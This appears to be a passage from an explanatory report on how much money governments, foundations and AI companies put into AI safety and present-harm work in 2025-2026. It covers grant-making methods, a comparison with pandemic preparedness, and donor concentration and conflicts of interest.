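Governments have put much smaller sums into institutes that study advanced AI. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. Congress gave the American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024. When the British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus set aside a present harm, but the government said the purpose was to concentrate on crime and national security, and did not mention extinction.

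### Present harms

The largest private effort on present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme, averaging $100 million a year, that covers democracy, education, work, the arts and security. The coalition's shared fund has started slowly, with a first announcement in May 2026 of just over $18 million. It had awarded $8 million of this and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

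The OpenAI Foundation also funds this kind of work. Nearly all of its 2025 grants ($40.5 million) went to 208 community groups, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 more that will share $50 million. In May 2026 the foundation set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

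Public regulators have larger budgets than any of these programmes, but they spend an unknown and probably small share on AI. The US Federal Trade Commission had about $425 million in 2024 for all its work, from reviewing mergers to policing scam calls. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which can act against biased hiring software, had about $455 million to address all types of workplace discrimination.

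Enforcement can also cover dangers that worry the other camp. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He used the term loosely, but California's taxpayers are now funding work on that danger.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Stage | What the money is for |
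|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Committed | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, to early autumn | Over $150 million | Grants | Biosecurity |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34.3 million | Recommended, part of it conditional | Humanity's survival and flourishing, mostly AI |
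| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | 2026 | Over $130 million | Being finalised in mid-2026 | Pandemics, cyberattacks, model safety, young people |
| UK AI Security Institute | From 2023 | £100 million | Public money announced at launch | Testing advanced AI |
| Humanity AI | Five years | $500 million | Pledged | Democracy, education, work, the arts, security |
| Humanity AI, shared fund | 2026 | $18 million | $8 million awarded | The same |
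| OpenAI Foundation, communities | 2026 | $50 million | Awarded | Community services, arts, local journalism |
| OpenAI Foundation, jobs | 2026 | $250 million | Set aside | Effects on work and the economy |
| US Federal Trade Commission | 2024 | About $425 million | Whole budget | Consumer protection and competition |

### Overlaps and yardsticks

Adding up the amounts in the table would count some money twice and mix promises with payments. The $130 million for resilience includes research on children's use of chatbots, which most people would call a present harm. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* describes the foundation's grants as "aligned" with Humanity AI, so adding the members' announcements to the coalition's $500 million might count the same dollars twice.

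The $1.8 billion figure in the *AI safety funder bulletin* has a similar weakness. It may count some money twice, because some grantmakers on the list give to others on it. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own. The bulletin warns about this, but the effect is small because the three funds most likely to pass on other funders' money expect to give only $30 million between them.

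Two guesses make up a third of the bulletin's total. It puts Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $350 million by doubling the growth in Longview's reported total over the first half of 2026. It puts the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million, based on $130 million in announced grants, and includes the foundation's work on pandemics and young people. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which would raise the total, possibly by a substantial amount.

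Even with generous allowances for error, the total is small beside what companies spend on building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and two of them later raised their plans. Private donors were expected to give about $1 for work on catastrophic AI risk for every $400 these companies planned to spend, mostly on data centres and chips. Humanity AI's pledge works out at $1 a year for every $7,250. These ratios don't show how much funding is enough, because safety research may cost far less than the computers it concerns.

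One yardstick, drawn from Jones's estimate of what society should spend, is 1 per cent of US GDP, or about $290 billion a year. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares this with worldwide spending of "just over $100m" in 2024 and finds a gap of several thousand times. That spending figure looks too low, because Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. On the 2026 estimates, the gap is about 160 times.

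Jones's estimate is doubtful once all ten years of cost are counted. But the corrected version of his model, combined with Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what money achieves, still led to a recommendation of $270 billion over ten years, or fifteen times the current rate. Under Jones's own guess about effectiveness, even the current $1.8 billion a year would be too much, so the model is of little use for deciding how much to spend without evidence about results.

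### How Coefficient Giving decides

Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, describes its traditional method as "marginalist". Each area has its own fund, and staff try to spend so that the last dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another. Berger says the foundation applies this rule within areas and only "sometimes" across them, and some budget decisions between worldviews remain zero-sum.

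The overall budget depends on the donors. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. All but a little over $200 million of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Berger gives no formula for comparing a lower chance of extinction with a child saved from malaria, so the split between causes still depends on the judgement of the foundation's leaders and on what Tuna and Moskovitz are willing to pay for.

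Berger used to doubt that work on AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He spent most of his career there on global health, and each year he expected AI progress to slow down. It didn't, and people who had predicted rapid progress were repeatedly more accurate than he was. The technical safety team also changed its view of what held the field back, concluding in early 2025 that better models had made safety experiments more useful and that researchers were now short of money and colleagues rather than ideas. It invited proposals and raised its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

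Berger warned in March 2026 that AI grants might not grow dramatically that year, because helping to found new organisations takes a lot of staff time. But within about six months, the foundation was expecting to nearly triple them. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants says this is mainly because advanced AI may arrive within a few years, and because organisations should start hiring before a possible wave of new donations reaches them.

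The foundation also sped up approval. A typical grant now needs the agreement of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved a first $10 million to help him start an institute. Faster approval makes sense if the danger is close, but it leaves fewer people to notice a bad grant.

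Nearly all of this evidence concerns how soon the danger might arrive and how many good applicants there are, and none of it measures how much a grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If returns are logarithmic, tripling the money in a field cuts the value of the next dollar to a third, unless the problem has become more important or the field has become better at using money. The foundation believes both have happened and may be right, but its staff largely built the field they are judging.

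The growth in the foundation's AI grants doesn't seem to have come from cuts elsewhere. Its biosecurity grants rose from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, and it increased its funding for GiveWell's global health recommendations to $175 million (GiveWell 2026). Global health might have received more if the foundation's leaders had worried less about AI.

Tallinn's fund applies the same marginal rule more formally, through a procedure it calls the S-Process:

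1. Outside evaluators estimate, for each applicant, how much good the next dollar would do as the grant gets larger.
2. They discuss their estimates and revise them.
3. Tallinn states how much he values letting each evaluator direct more of his money.
4. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money and proposes grants.
5. Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve evaluators. It chose three to represent fairness and three to represent freedom. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the idea of accumulative risk, was on the fairness panel. That panel directed $1.8 million, slightly less than planned, while the freedom panel directed $14 million, against a planned maximum of $4 million. The gap shows that hiring evaluators with different concerns doesn't guarantee those concerns a fixed share of the money. It doesn't prove that the fund neglected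 fairness, because the panels often funded work outside their own themes.

### The test of pandemic preparedness

Loss of control has no precedent, which might explain why governments spend so little on it. Pandemics are a useful test of this explanation, because governments have a long history of dealing with them and also have forecasts of worse ones.

The 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that preparing would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At that rate, preparing the whole world would cost $8 billion to $16 billion a year. Covid-19 appeared within months and cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, according to an estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite. If better preparation had cut that cost by 1%, the saving would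 have paid for worldwide preparation for at least ten years.

Before Covid, governments ignored most of the advice from the 11 or more expert reviews that followed the 2009 flu pandemic. Covid increased preparedness funding only modestly. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Governments and foundations set up a Pandemic Fund that year, and by the end of 2024 it had awarded about $885 million, less than a tenth of one year's shortfall. In the United States, the White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in 2021, but Congress funded only a small part of it. Congress had by then approved about $4.6 trillion for Covid relief, some seventy times the cost of the plan.

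The Pandemic Fund didn't exist before Covid, so a precedent helps to attract money, but it is far from enough. A 2009 study of natural disasters by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra suggests that voters are part of the reason. They compared American counties' votes in presidential elections with federal disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Floods and storms differ from pandemics, but the incentive is much the same, because voters can see relief payments more easily than damage that was prevented.

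Politicians have even less reason to prepare for a loss of control over AI, because hardly any voters name it as the country's main problem. Evidence from a real pandemic didn't persuade them to spend $65 billion, so better forecasts of an AI catastrophe probably won't persuade them to spend Jones's 1% of GDP. Private donors, who don't face elections, have filled part of the gap in both fields.

### A few donors and the companies they study

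Private funding of AI safety depends on very few donors. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of it in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to a little over half in 2026, but the three largest funders would still provide about nine-tenths.

One advantage of concentrated funding is that a single donor can back an idea long before it is respectable. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project to train safety researchers, which began with five fellows and now takes around 100 people at a time. But if Tuna and Moskovitz changed their minds, much of the field would lose its income. Researchers who disagree with a dominant funder also have few other places to apply.

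Some people have also worked for more than one funder, or evaluate grants for a funder while leading an organization it supports. Jacob Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving before Taylor announced him as the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences. Two of Tallinn's evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That round's recommendations included $1.6 million for the institute, of which only $46,000 came from the panel on which they sat. There is therefore no sign that they steered the money to themselves, but it is hard to find evaluators without such ties in a field this small.

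Money from the AI companies raises an older problem. For decades, the makers of leaded petrol paid for all the research on it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped start an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Tallinn and the Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, also contributed. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside groups, including METR, that will assess its safety work with what it calls "deep access" to its internal systems. ITPro notes that political pressure led the company to do this. Such access is very useful, but an assessor who depends on the company for it has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

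The OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest is larger because of its wealth. Nearly all its assets are a stake in OpenAI, though it describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently of the company (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). If research it funded led to strict regulation and cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $16.7 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Donors outside the companies can have similar ties. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021.

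It helps that the funders of research on AI risk, unlike those of research on leaded petrol, don't all want the same answer. A company gains if researchers find its product safe. A donor who already fears extinction may prefer applicants who share that fear. These biases push in opposite directions but may not cancel out. Public institutes could check the work of both sides, but their budgets are small and some also take company money.

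The balance may soon shift towards the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public good, which would hold $100 billion if the company reaches a value of $2 trillion. La Nación estimates that this fund, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and a gift of shares from Elon Musk total almost $300 billion, more than three times the assets of the Gates Foundation. Neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation had published detailed plans for the money. If 1% of the total went to work on catastrophic AI risk each year, it would provide about $3 billion, more than the 2026 total for all the donors in the bulletin, though the amount would shrink whenever AI shares fell.
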